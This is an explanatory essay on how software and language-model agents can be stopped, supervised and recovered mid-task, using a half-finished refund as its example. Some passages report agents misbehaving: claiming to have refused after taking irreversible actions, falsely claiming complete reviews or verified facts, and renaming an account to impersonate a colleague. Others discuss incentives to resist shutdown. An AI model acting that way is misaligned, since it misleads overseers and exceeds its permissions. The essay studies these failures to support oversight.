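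Cancelling a call can itself leave the outcome unknown. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to ignore a cancellation if the request has already finished or cannot be cancelled. It also advises the agent's side to ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. If an operator cancels the refund call while the provider is processing it, the harness may therefore discard the confirmation that the money has moved.

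Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It holds effects during an approval pause and blocks them after a cancellation. None of the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate produced an effect during the pause. However, Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, and the result holds only if the agent has no way around the gate. Such a gate could hold the email in the refund example if the email had to pass through it, but it could not bring back the refund request, which had already left when the agent stopped.

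## Is there a neutral stopping state in software?

Some software tasks have a neutral stopping state, in which an agent can stop for any length of time without making anything worse. Most have one only at certain points, such as before the agent's first external effect or between finishing one refund and starting the next. Partway through a refund, every available stop makes something worse, and the agent or its harness can only look for the least harmful one.

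### When doing nothing costs nothing

An agent that only reads can stop at any moment. If the harness ends the run while the agent is searching last year's invoices for double charges, the invoices are unchanged, and the company loses some computing time and an answer it can ask for again. An agent can also stop at any moment while editing code on a separate branch (a private copy that programmers later merge or delete) or during a database transaction, whose changes take effect only when the program commits them. Someone must still discard the transaction, because an open transaction may hold locks that block other programs.

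For tasks like these, quitting is a good response to doubt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes that agents fail safely by withdrawing from situations that look too ambiguous or risky. The paper tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios and concluded that quitting can improve safety with little loss of performance. The argument is strongest for an agent that has not changed anything yet.

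Longer tasks can have neutral points along the way, which are the nearest thing in software to a road shoulder. An agent that corrects 100 double billings one at a time reaches such a point after each correction. These points exist only if the designer arranges the work that way. If the agent cancels all 100 invoices first and then requests all 100 refunds, it has no neutral place to stop for most of the task.

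### After the first external effect

Tandon and colleagues point out that the minimal risk condition assumes that less motion means less risk. Once a software agent has changed something outside its own workspace, stopping it does not necessarily reduce the risk, because what it has already started can still cause harm.

An agent may also claim to have stopped when it has not. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. A supervisor who read only the final message would believe that nothing had happened, so the benchmark also checks the record of tool calls.

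Humanoid robots have a physical version of this problem, since cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that a fail-safe robot must end up in a configuration with acceptable remaining risk, and that an emergency stop can achieve this only from some starting states. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), the robot keeps estimating whether it can stop upright. It attempts an upright stop only if all its recent estimates are good enough, and otherwise switches to a fallback for falling. Similarly, the refund agent could have stopped without harm before it cancelled the invoice, but not after the refund request.

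### A definition and a formula

In a *safe stopping state*, the expected harm stays acceptable until someone takes over, and neither the agent nor anything it started can take further action. To choose among the states that an agent can still reach, a designer could estimate the expected loss of each one and take the lowest:

*expected loss = C + h × T*

Here *C* is the expected loss from reaching the state, including harm from mistakes on the way, *h* is the loss per hour of staying there, and *T* is the expected number of hours until someone takes over. This formula is a proposal and does not come from any standard. The nearest precedent is a patent assigned to Ford, *Vehicle anomalous-condition response during autonomous driving* (Kotte, Maus and Srinivasan, 2022), which describes a computer that ranks minimal risk manoeuvres by expected risk score.

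The refund agent can stop in at least three ways. It can freeze at once. It can ask the provider what happened to the refund, record the answer and release the lock on the customer's record. Or it can reverse everything by recovering the refund, if it went through, and reinstating the old invoice. To keep the comparison short, suppose the company's systems hold back the scheduled email and revoke the administrator token at the end of all three. The dollar figures below are invented.

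- **Freezing** costs nothing to reach but $12 an hour afterwards. Of this, $6 is for colleagues who need the locked record, and $2 is for the half-corrected accounts. The other $4 is for a chance of 1 in 120 each hour that someone sees an unresolved refund and sends another $480.
- **Looking up the refund and releasing the lock** costs $5 to reach, because there is about a 1 in 100 chance that an agent that has just failed will misread the answer and lose the company $480. Only the $2 an hour for the half-corrected accounts remains.
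- **Reversing everything** includes the same lookup and costs another $90 in fees, customer annoyance and the risk that the reversal goes wrong. The accounts are then consistent again, but the customer is still overcharged, at $0.50 an hour.

| Stop | Loss in getting there | Loss per hour | Total if someone takes over after 12 minutes | After 8 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at once | $0 | $12 | $2.40 | $96 | $864 |
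| Look up the refund, release the lock | $5 | $2 | $5.40 | $21 | $149 |
| Reverse everything | $95 | $0.50 | $95.10 | $99 | $131 |

Freezing is best if help arrives within half an hour. Looking up the refund is best if help takes between half an hour and 60 hours, and reversing everything is best if it takes longer. On a weekday morning the agent should probably freeze and call someone, but on the Friday evening before a long weekend it should not.

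The last switch depends on the debatable assumption that half-corrected accounts do more harm per hour than leaving a customer overcharged. If the company puts the cost of leaving the customer overcharged at $2 an hour or more, reversal is never better than the lookup. The lookup's advantage over freezing is more robust, because the lookup removes two sources of hourly loss at a small cost.

Even the stopping state with the lowest expected loss may lose more than the company will accept. Brettin and colleagues make the same point about cars by distinguishing a minimal risk condition from a safe state. If the company will accept an expected loss of at most $50, freezing is safe for a little over four hours and the lookup for 22.5 hours. Reversal is never safe, because the expected loss from reaching it is already above $50. The agent therefore has no safe stopping state for a 72-hour wait,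 and the company would have to shorten the wait, for example by paying someone to be on call.

The formula also simplifies how losses build up over time. Losses often come in jumps, as when the nightly job runs or the safe period for retrying a payment ends, so a careful estimate would calculate the loss for each hour and add these up. The wait is also hard to predict when many agents stop together, as happened with the queue for Waymo's remote staff. An agent that assumes its usual waiting time will then freeze too often.

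### Why "do nothing" fails as a baseline

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, met a similar problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for how much the current state of the world differs from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison. The choice of baseline then strongly affects which behavior is penalized.

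Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds, and each has a counterpart in the refund example:

- **The starting state.** The agent pays for any difference from the world as it was at the beginning, including differences it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents under two of the three penalties tested took a dish off the conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. A refund agent with this baseline might reverse a correction that a colleague had made in the meantime.
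- **Inaction.** The comparison is with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer but creates another bad incentive, called *offsetting*. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt put it back afterwards, because without the agent the vase would have broken. The refund agent would collect its reward for the refund and then take the money back.
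- **Stepwise inaction.** At each step, the comparison is with doing nothing instead of the latest action. The agent pays for each change only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version, partly so that not acting would carry no penalty. That is reasonable for a robot standing in a room, but it also means that an agent that freezes halfway through a refund receives no penalty, whatever state it leaves behind.

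Research on side effects includes examples of this failure. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. When the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as a side effect. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the original inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Doing nothing is a safe default only if the world would stay safe without the agent's next action, which is often not the case when a task is half-finished.

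Some penalties for side effects also give an agent no reason to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline that looks ahead penalises the agent for the future broken vase when it opens the door, but gives it no credit for closing the door afterwards. Likewise, the agent in the refund example gains nothing by releasing the lock. Turner and colleagues penalise any change in what the agent could achieve, including improvements, so their measure could even penalise releasing the lock.

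Several repairs each help with only part of the problem. *Inaction rollouts* compare the futures that follow from acting and from not acting, which catches delayed harm such as a vase that breaks two steps later, but they still treat inaction as the standard. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default than inaction for the car, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a policy known to be safe, but this takes time and is not always possible.

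*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes another repair, which is to give the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It also proposes that the agent keep receiving rewards for states in which its current task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They also point out that many tasks have no distinct moment of completion.

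Preserving future tasks is still a useful idea for stopping, because the agent usually doesn't know whether the person taking over will want to finish the refund or undo it. Looking up the refund keeps both choices open. Choosing which future tasks to protect is an unsolved problem in general, but a refund involves only a few, which are finishing it, reversing it, or explaining it to the customer.

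Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, can be used to measure how much a stop rules out. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Unlike a simple test of whether the agent can get back to the baseline, it distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. With the stepwise baseline, this measure and Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility*, which uses goals instead of states, avoided all the bad incentives tested. But the worlds were tiny, and the program had an exact model of what would follow from doing nothing, which no harness has for a payment provider. Work on language-model agents has begun to draw on this research, and both *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) and Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability.

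Inaction is more useful for judging whether the company should have used an agent at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and call performance below it detrimental. An agent may choose the best stop available and still leave the customer worse off than if it had never started. That is a good reason to improve the agent, but it doesn't help a harness that has to stop now, because the harness can no longer reach a state in which the agent was never deployed.

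### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent a learning agent from coming to avoid or seek interruption. Their term *safe interruptibility* does not refer to where an agent should stop, though it may sound as if it does.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

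Orseau and Armstrong describe a scheme in which an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour with an *interruption policy*, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, a related method, lacks it because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including during interruptions, but a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

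The definition requires the property to hold for any interruption policy, so it cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. A refund agent could be safely interruptible even if its interruption policy sent every unanswered refund request again. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this gap. For scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., they want the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm to them, and they say this may need "a completely different solution".

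Both properties matter because an agent that resists stopping may never carry out the lookup its designers planned, and one that accepts every stop command can still leave the lock in place.

### What a badly built harness does not excuse

The formula compares only reachable states, so Smith's objection to the minimal risk condition also applies to it. If the harness loses the refund's identifier in a crash, freezing is the only stop left, and it therefore counts as the best one under the formula. This means that a worse harness meets the standard more easily.

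Smith's distinction solves this if the company makes the calculation twice. The *attainable* stop is the cheapest state that this harness can reach in its present condition. The *expected* stop is the cheapest state that a well-built harness could reach with the same platforms in the same condition. If someone takes over after eight hours, the crashed harness loses $96 and a well-built one would have lost $21, so the $75 difference measures the harness's failure. An outage at the payment provider, by contrast, raises the cost of both stops.

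In his essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests using the expected condition to define the standard and the attainable one to describe what happened. For agents, it is hard to decide what counts as a well-built harness, since a critic can always imagine a better one. A modest minimum would be a harness that saves a record of each tool call before sending it and can later query the platform for the call's outcome. Without these capabilities, an agent cannot determine the state of its work after a crash.

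### An ordered list of stops

Few companies will estimate hourly losses for every task, so a ranked list of stops would be more practical. For driving, Smith once proposed a hierarchy that ran from stopping in an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also argues for hierarchies, because a car can lose its abilities in many ways.

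A comparable list for agents, from best to worst, might be:

1. **Untouched.** Nothing outside has changed, and the harness has discarded any draft, branch or open transaction.
2. **Finished unit.** The agent has completed the correction it was working on and has not begun the next.
3. **Settled.** The work is half done, but the agent knows the result of every request, has released its locks and has recorded what remains.
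4. **Contained.** Some results are unknown, but the platforms reject the agent's token and hold its messages, so nothing more can go out.
5. **Bare halt.** The loop has ended, and everything else is as the agent left it.

The list ranks stopping states without accounting for the expense or harm of reaching them. In the example, reversing everything moves the agent back towards the first entry but costs $95. A faulty agent that tries to finish its unit may also do more harm before it stops, as the Cruise car did by pulling over. An agent that cannot trust its own records should therefore accept a lower entry on the list.

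*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four fallbacks for a robot with no acceptable action left: stop, back up to an earlier state, plan again, and call a human operator. Stopping comes first because the design assumes that engineers have verified a braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. For a software agent processing a refund, nobody can verify in advance that stopping is acceptable at every point. The paper also recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is useless, and the same applies to software agents.

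*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) defines levels of capability for agents, from full use of their tools down to read-only access. An agent with read-only access can find out what happened to a refund, but it can't release a lock, because that requires a write. A supervising program that restricts a failing agent to read-only access would therefore prevent it from reaching the settled state, unless something else releases the lock.

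The main objection to any general list is that the right order depends on the task. In the refund example, a longer wait alone changes the ranking. Releasing the lock helps there, but an agent that stops while moving a customer database may need to keep its lock so that other programs don't read half-moved records. Some services should not stop at all, and the list doesn't cover them. Driving has the same problem, and BSI notes that the form of the minimal risk condition depends heavily on the operational design domain.

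The objection is right about the middle of the list. The ends are more stable, since it is hard to think of a task that can safely stop for which simply halting would be better than leaving everything untouched. Smith's rule that cars should stop outside the active lanes suggests that an agent should at least look up any unknown outcome it can before stopping. Beyond that, someone who knows the work has to rank the stopping states for each kind of task, and revise the ranking when a platform changes how long it keeps a lock or an idempotency key.

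## How can a supervisor tell that an agent has crashed or stalled?

A crashed agent cannot choose where to stop, and an agent that keeps repeating the same steps may never recognize that it should stop, so a supervisor outside the agent has to detect the failure. The supervisor is usually another program but may be a person. Engineers have worked on detecting crashes for decades and have good partial solutions. It is harder to detect that an agent is still running but making no progress.

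### Watchdogs, heartbeats and timeouts

A *watchdog timer* counts down while a program runs, and the program has to keep resetting it. If the timer reaches zero, it triggers a response such as a restart. A *heartbeat* does the same job across a network. The agent's harness sends a short "still running" message every few seconds, and the supervisor raises an alarm if no message arrives within a set *timeout*.

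The alarm may be false, because a crash is only one reason for silence. The harness may be waiting for a slow disk, or the network may be delaying its messages. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". He mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds, and says that some programs have frozen for several minutes while their language runtime cleared unused memory.

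Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), explain why a supervisor can only guess whether an agent has crashed in an *asynchronous* system, where nothing limits how long a message or a single step of a program may take. However long the supervisor has waited, the next heartbeat may still arrive. They therefore accept detectors that make mistakes and specify which mistakes are tolerable. *Completeness* requires a detector to eventually suspect every process that has crashed, and *accuracy* limits how often it suspects healthy ones. A detector needs both, because one that suspected every process would be complete but would not help the supervisor tell which had crashed.

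They also describe a simple detector that adjusts its own timeouts. If a heartbeat arrives from a process it already suspects, the detector clears the process and lengthens that process's timeout. In many real systems this eventually stops enough of the false alarms, but that isn't guaranteed in a fully asynchronous system.

Their algorithms also limit the damage from a bad detector. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the processes may never reach a joint decision, but they won't reach conflicting ones. A refund system should likewise ensure that a false alarm can delay a refund but not cause a second one.

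### Choosing a timeout

A short timeout detects crashes quickly but raises more false alarms. In an invented example, a company runs 100 refund agents around the clock, and three of them crash each day. Across the fleet, healthy agents fall silent for more than 30 seconds 120 times a day, for more than 2 minutes six times a day, for more than 10 minutes about twice a week, and for more than an hour about once a month. Each false alarm costs $5 in staff time. An undetected crash costs $12 an hour, as in the earlier example of the frozen refund agent, or $300 an hour if the agent has locked a record that a whole call centre needs.

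| Timeout | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real crashes | Daily cost if a crash costs $12 an hour | Daily cost if a crash costs $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 120 | 2% | $600 | $608 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 33% | $31 | $60 |
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | 91% | $8 | $152 |
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 99% | $36 | $900 |

Of these timeouts, 10 minutes is best at the lower cost and 2 minutes is best at the higher one. The 30-second timeout is a poor choice at either cost, and staff will probably start to ignore alarms if 98% of them are false.

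The table is based on the assumption that a false alarm leads only to a check by staff. If the supervisor instead starts a replacement while the first agent is still running, both may work on the same refund, and a false alarm could cost $480.

### Stopping an agent wrongly declared dead

A *lease* is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. This frees the record if an agent crashes, but doesn't stop an agent that was only paused. When that agent resumes, it continues from the step it had reached, with no sign that its lease has expired and a replacement has taken over. Checking the lease just before each write doesn't solve this, because the pause may fall between the check and the write. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

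His remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lease. In his example, the first client receives token 33 and then pauses. The lease expires, and a second client receives token 34 and writes to the storage service. When the first client resumes and tries to write with token 33, the storage service rejects the write because it has already processed a higher token. The documentation for etcd (a data store that many systems use for locks) and Hazelcast (a data platform) demonstrates the same technique.

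Fencing works only if the service that receives the request checks the token. The service also can't act on token 34 until a request carries it, so the replacement should present its token before it reads the customer's record. If a payment company doesn't offer this check, the company running the agents could send all payments through its own gateway, similar to Khan's SoundGate, and check the tokens there.

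A blunter method is to kill the suspected agent's process and revoke its access before starting a replacement. Chandra and Toueg describe an earlier system, Isis, that likewise forced a process to crash if the others wrongly suspected it of having crashed. This prevents the agent and its replacement from acting at once, but if the agent was only slow, killing it can leave a task such as a refund half-finished.

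Not every lock needs this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent errors. If two agents search the same invoices, the company pays slightly more for computing, but if both refund the same invoice, they could pay the customer twice.

### Supervision trees

After detecting a crash, a supervisor needs a rule for what to do next. A well-known set of rules comes from Erlang, a programming language that engineers at Ericsson designed for telephone systems. Armstrong (2003), one of its creators, describes a *supervision tree*, in which worker processes carry out tasks and supervisor processes start, stop and restart the workers. Every supervisor except the topmost has another supervisor above it. A worker that meets an error it cannot correct terminates with an error signal and leaves recovery to its supervisor.

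Erlang's *OTP Design Principles*, the guide to the language's standard framework, sets out three main restart strategies:

- *One for one* restarts only the process that ended. This suits independent tasks, such as agents working for different customers.
- *One for all* stops and restarts every process under the supervisor. This suits processes that cannot work correctly without one another.
- *Rest for one* restarts the process that ended and any that started after it, which may depend on it.

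A supervisor also has a restart limit, by default one restart in any five seconds. If its workers exceed the limit, the supervisor stops them all and then itself. The supervisor above it must then either restart it or stop too, so a fault that restarting cannot fix moves up the tree. Limits multiply across levels, so if two levels each allow 10 restarts, a worker that keeps crashing restarts 100 times before the application stops.

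A limit triggered by two restarts in five seconds catches rapid crashes but not slow ones. Suppose a refund agent works for ten minutes, requests a $480 refund and then crashes. If each new run sends a fresh request, the system could pay out six refunds an hour, or $2,880, without reaching the limit. An agent therefore also needs a limit on restarts per task.

Besides restarts, Armstrong recommends falling back to simpler tasks. If a task keeps failing, the system should attempt a simpler one, then a simpler one still, as the aim shifts from full service to protecting the system from damage. This is close to a minimal risk condition. For example, a refund agent's supervisor could stop trying to correct the bill and only look up the refund, and if that failed too, alert a member of staff. Armstrong also wants the reason for each failure saved in a log that survives the crash.

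*Let It Crash* (2014) compares restarting to unplugging a router and plugging it back in. This works well as long as the system can return to a known state, but agents often cannot. A restarted refund agent may have a clean memory, but its earlier external effects remain. Restarting from a saved checkpoint does not undo them, because the checkpoint does not contain the payment company's records.

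haskell-distributed, a project that follows Erlang's approach in another programming language, leaves users to decide whether restarting a process with side effects is safe. Erlang has a suitable setting for the doubtful cases. A supervisor never restarts a process marked *temporary*, and an agent that has begun a refund could carry that mark until someone has checked what it did.

### Alive but getting nowhere

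Heartbeats and supervision trees are designed for processes that fall silent or end with an error, but a language-model agent can fail without doing either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, Villanova University, 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy it and start a server.

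The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then wrote "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and asked him for the location. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. A heartbeat would not have revealed the problem, because the harness was running and the model was answering every prompt.

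A *budget* on steps, money or time would eventually end such a run. *Detect off-rail agents*, a guide from the workflow software vendor Camunda, describes a limit on model calls, with a warning as the agent approaches it. When the agent reaches the limit, the workflow can pass the task to a person. A budget limits the loss but does not measure progress, so, like a timeout, it can end long but healthy runs if it is too tight and let a stuck agent waste more if it is too loose. Camunda warns against raising the limit for an agent that keeps repeating a tool call, because this only lets it spend more before it fails.

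*Loop detection* looks for repetition. Camunda lists several signs that an agent is stuck:

- It stays in one state for much longer than usual.
- It repeats tool calls with similar inputs.
- It uses more and more text without approaching an answer.
- It takes much longer than comparable runs.

None of these signs is proof, since an agent may have good reason to call the same tool many times. Camunda therefore advises reading them together. A detector that counted only repeated tool calls would probably have missed the 81-turn wait, because the agent was repeating a reply. A rule to alert a person after five such replies would have saved 76 turns, but the alert would have come too late to prevent the renaming or the misdirected message.

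A *progress check against the environment* compares what the agent has recorded with what the outside system shows. Checking the recipient would have exposed the mistake before the wait began, because the chat header displayed Mike Chen's name. For a refund, the supervisor can ask the payment provider whether the refund exists. The method fails if the relevant information is unavailable, out of date or, like Stripe's "Refunded" status, easy to misread.

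Asking the agent about its progress is an unreliable check. Wang and colleagues cite research in which 68% of coding agent runs skipped files the agent had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or did not disclose that it had skipped files.

### What 95 failed runs contained

An *independent judge*, usually a second language model, can read the record of a run and look for errors the agent missed. This is useful only if the record contains signs of the error. Wang and colleagues looked for such signs in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from the public collection Who&When. Most of the tasks were research questions or programming problems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it and any response.

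Faults usually occurred early. In the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible another two-thirds of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked up a fact.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one case, an agent checking distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

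An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). No response in any run completely removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one.

That last result does not show how often agents recover, because the study covered only failed runs and, for each one, selected a fault whose consequences lasted until the failure. If a response had fully repaired the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The finding about unused evidence is more informative, because it shows that many failures were detectable from the record while the run was still going.

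Erlang's supervisors distinguish a normal exit from an abnormal one, but an agent's harness can make a crash look like a normal exit. Who&When includes 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator that plans and tracks the work. In 26 of these runs (45%), the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of the 26, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A supervisor that only waited for an answer would have recorded these tasks as complete. Who&When's human annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator.

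The researchers found these crashes with a text search, so this result does not depend on anyone's judgement. The other results depend on the judgement of a language model, Anthropic's Claude. One instance read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. No human annotated a sample for comparison. The closest check comes from the Who&When runs, in which human labellers had marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs, although the start of a fault is not quite the same thing as the decisive mistake. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records.

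The sample is also limited because the researchers annotated fewer than half of the runs they had prepared. Both source collections date from 2025, so newer models may fail differently. No run changed a shared or outside system, so the study doesn't cover cases like a refund left half finished.

### Which checks would have helped

For each fault, the annotator also listed the checks that could have detected it and reached the faulty state, and named the most direct one. The table gives the results for six of them. A *task contract* sets a task's scope and completion test before work begins. *Provenance* means recording the source of every stored fact, so the harness can reject claims without a source.

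| Check | Runs it would have reached, out of 95 | Runs in which it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Check against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

The figure for stall rules is low because 72 of the 95 runs ended with a wrong answer and only 23 with no answer. A budget or loop detector is of little use against an agent that promptly finishes with a wrong answer.

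The figure for judges is probably too high. A language model estimated what another language model would have caught, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. Wang and colleagues cite a larger test in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of the runs. Every run in their own study had failed, so the table cannot show how often each check would interrupt a healthy run. It therefore provides some evidence about what Chandra and Toueg call completeness, but none about accuracy.

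Still, even an imperfect check can be valuable on a long task if the system corrects the errors it finds. Wang and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. If nothing corrects errors, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. The share rises to about 60% if the system has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real agents.

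A second check helps less if it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors pass both. If the second check misses 60% of the errors the first missed, because both read the same faulty log, 12% pass both.

Wang and colleagues cite a study of programs that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the programs exploited a source of evidence that the programs shared. At the same level of safety, requiring independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. A judge supervising a refund agent should therefore read the payment provider's records directly, in addition to the agent's log.

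## How can half-finished transactions be undone or completed?

When an agent stops partway through a task, someone must either undo its steps or finish the task. Databases have long done both automatically. Their methods work because a database controls everything it may have to restore, whereas an agent usually works across systems that belong to several companies.

### Within one database

Databases usually make a transaction all-or-nothing with a *write-ahead log*, a file in which the database describes each change before it alters the stored data. Suppose the accounting system cancels the overcharged invoice and issues a correct one in a single transaction:

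1. The database logs the old and new contents of the first invoice, and may then alter the invoice itself.
2. It does the same for the second invoice.
3. It adds a line to the log marking the transaction as committed, and waits until that line is safely on disk.
4. It reports success.

When a database restarts after a crash, it reads the log. If the transaction's commit line is there, the database completes the transaction by repeating any change that had not yet reached the stored data. Otherwise, it undoes the transaction by restoring the old contents recorded in the log.

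A harness can use part of this method by recording each tool call before sending it. But it can't write the old contents back into a payment company's records, so it can only use the log to decide what to do next.

### Two-phase commit

*Two-phase commit* extends the all-or-nothing guarantee to several systems. In the first phase, a program called the *coordinator* asks every participant to prepare. A participant that can do its part saves the changes in its own log, locks the affected records and votes yes. In the second phase, the coordinator decides to commit if all participants voted yes, or to abort if any voted no or failed to answer in time. It logs the decision and sends it to the participants.

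A participant can abort on its own before voting, but after voting yes it must accept the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator then fails, the participant can't safely commit, because another participant may have voted no, or safely abort, because the coordinator may already have told another participant to commit. It therefore keeps its records locked until the coordinator recovers or another participant passes on the decision. An administrator can force a decision sooner, but that decision may contradict what the other participants did.

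For the refund, the payment provider would have to reserve the $480 and wait for another company's server, perhaps for days. Few outside services will do this, and *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary web services and mail servers do not offer the commit protocols it would require. An agent would also hold locks for longer than an ordinary program, because the locks would stay in place while the model generated its next step or a person considered an approval.

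### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for tasks that last too long to hold locks throughout. A saga splits a task into steps *T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*. Each step commits separately and has its own compensation, *C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ*. If step *Tⱼ* fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order by running *Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁*.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that books a trip in steps, starting with a flight to Berlin, then a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

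Sagas avoid long locks, but other people can see and act on the intermediate states. Compensation leaves traces, such as a cancellation fee, and if it fails, the system has to retry it or ask a person to step in. It also needs details from the original step, so Chang and Geng save booking references, cancellation deadlines and the dependencies between bookings outside the model's working context.

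### A better order for the refund

A saga is easier to recover if the easily reversed steps come first and the hard-to-reverse step comes as late as possible. After that step, the saga should contain only steps that the system can repeat until they succeed. The agent in the refund example requested the refund before it had issued the new invoice, which left it with unfinished work on both sides of the hardest step. A better order would be:

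1. Save the plan and the refund's idempotency key in a log that survives a crash.
2. Cancel the old invoice and issue the new one in a single database transaction.
3. Release the lock on the customer's record and leave a note that a refund is pending.
4. Request the refund, using the saved key.
5. When the provider confirms the refund, record it in the accounts, email the customer and revoke the administrator token.

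If the agent crashes during step 2, the database undoes any partial changes. If it crashes later, the new invoice is already in place, and anyone who takes over can see that the remaining problem is the $480 refund. This works only if the accounting system accepts both invoice changes in one transaction. If it doesn't, the agent could crash between the two changes, but that gap is short and lies within the company's own systems.

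When a step fails, completing the transaction another way is sometimes better than compensating for the earlier steps. If the provider refuses the refund because the customer's card has expired, the saga's rule would be to cancel the new invoice and reinstate the old one, even though the old one is known to be wrong. It would be better to keep the new invoice and return the $480 another way, such as by crediting the customer's account.

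### Settling an unknown outcome

Choosing the right compensations in a saga requires knowing which steps succeeded. Suppose the reply to the refund request is lost, and the harness treats the refund as failed and reinstates the old invoice. If the refund had gone through, the accounts would show an invoice for $960 against net payments of $480, and the company might bill the customer again.

An idempotency key makes a retry safe because the receiver stores the key with the result of the request and returns that result if the same key arrives again. The receiver must save the key and carry out the request as a single unit, because otherwise a crash between the two could leave a payment with no record of its key.

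The sender also has to reuse the key, so a harness that generates a random key for each attempt has no protection. The harness can instead build the key from details of the task, such as the invoice number and the reason for the refund. A restarted agent would then produce the same key even if it had lost its memory.

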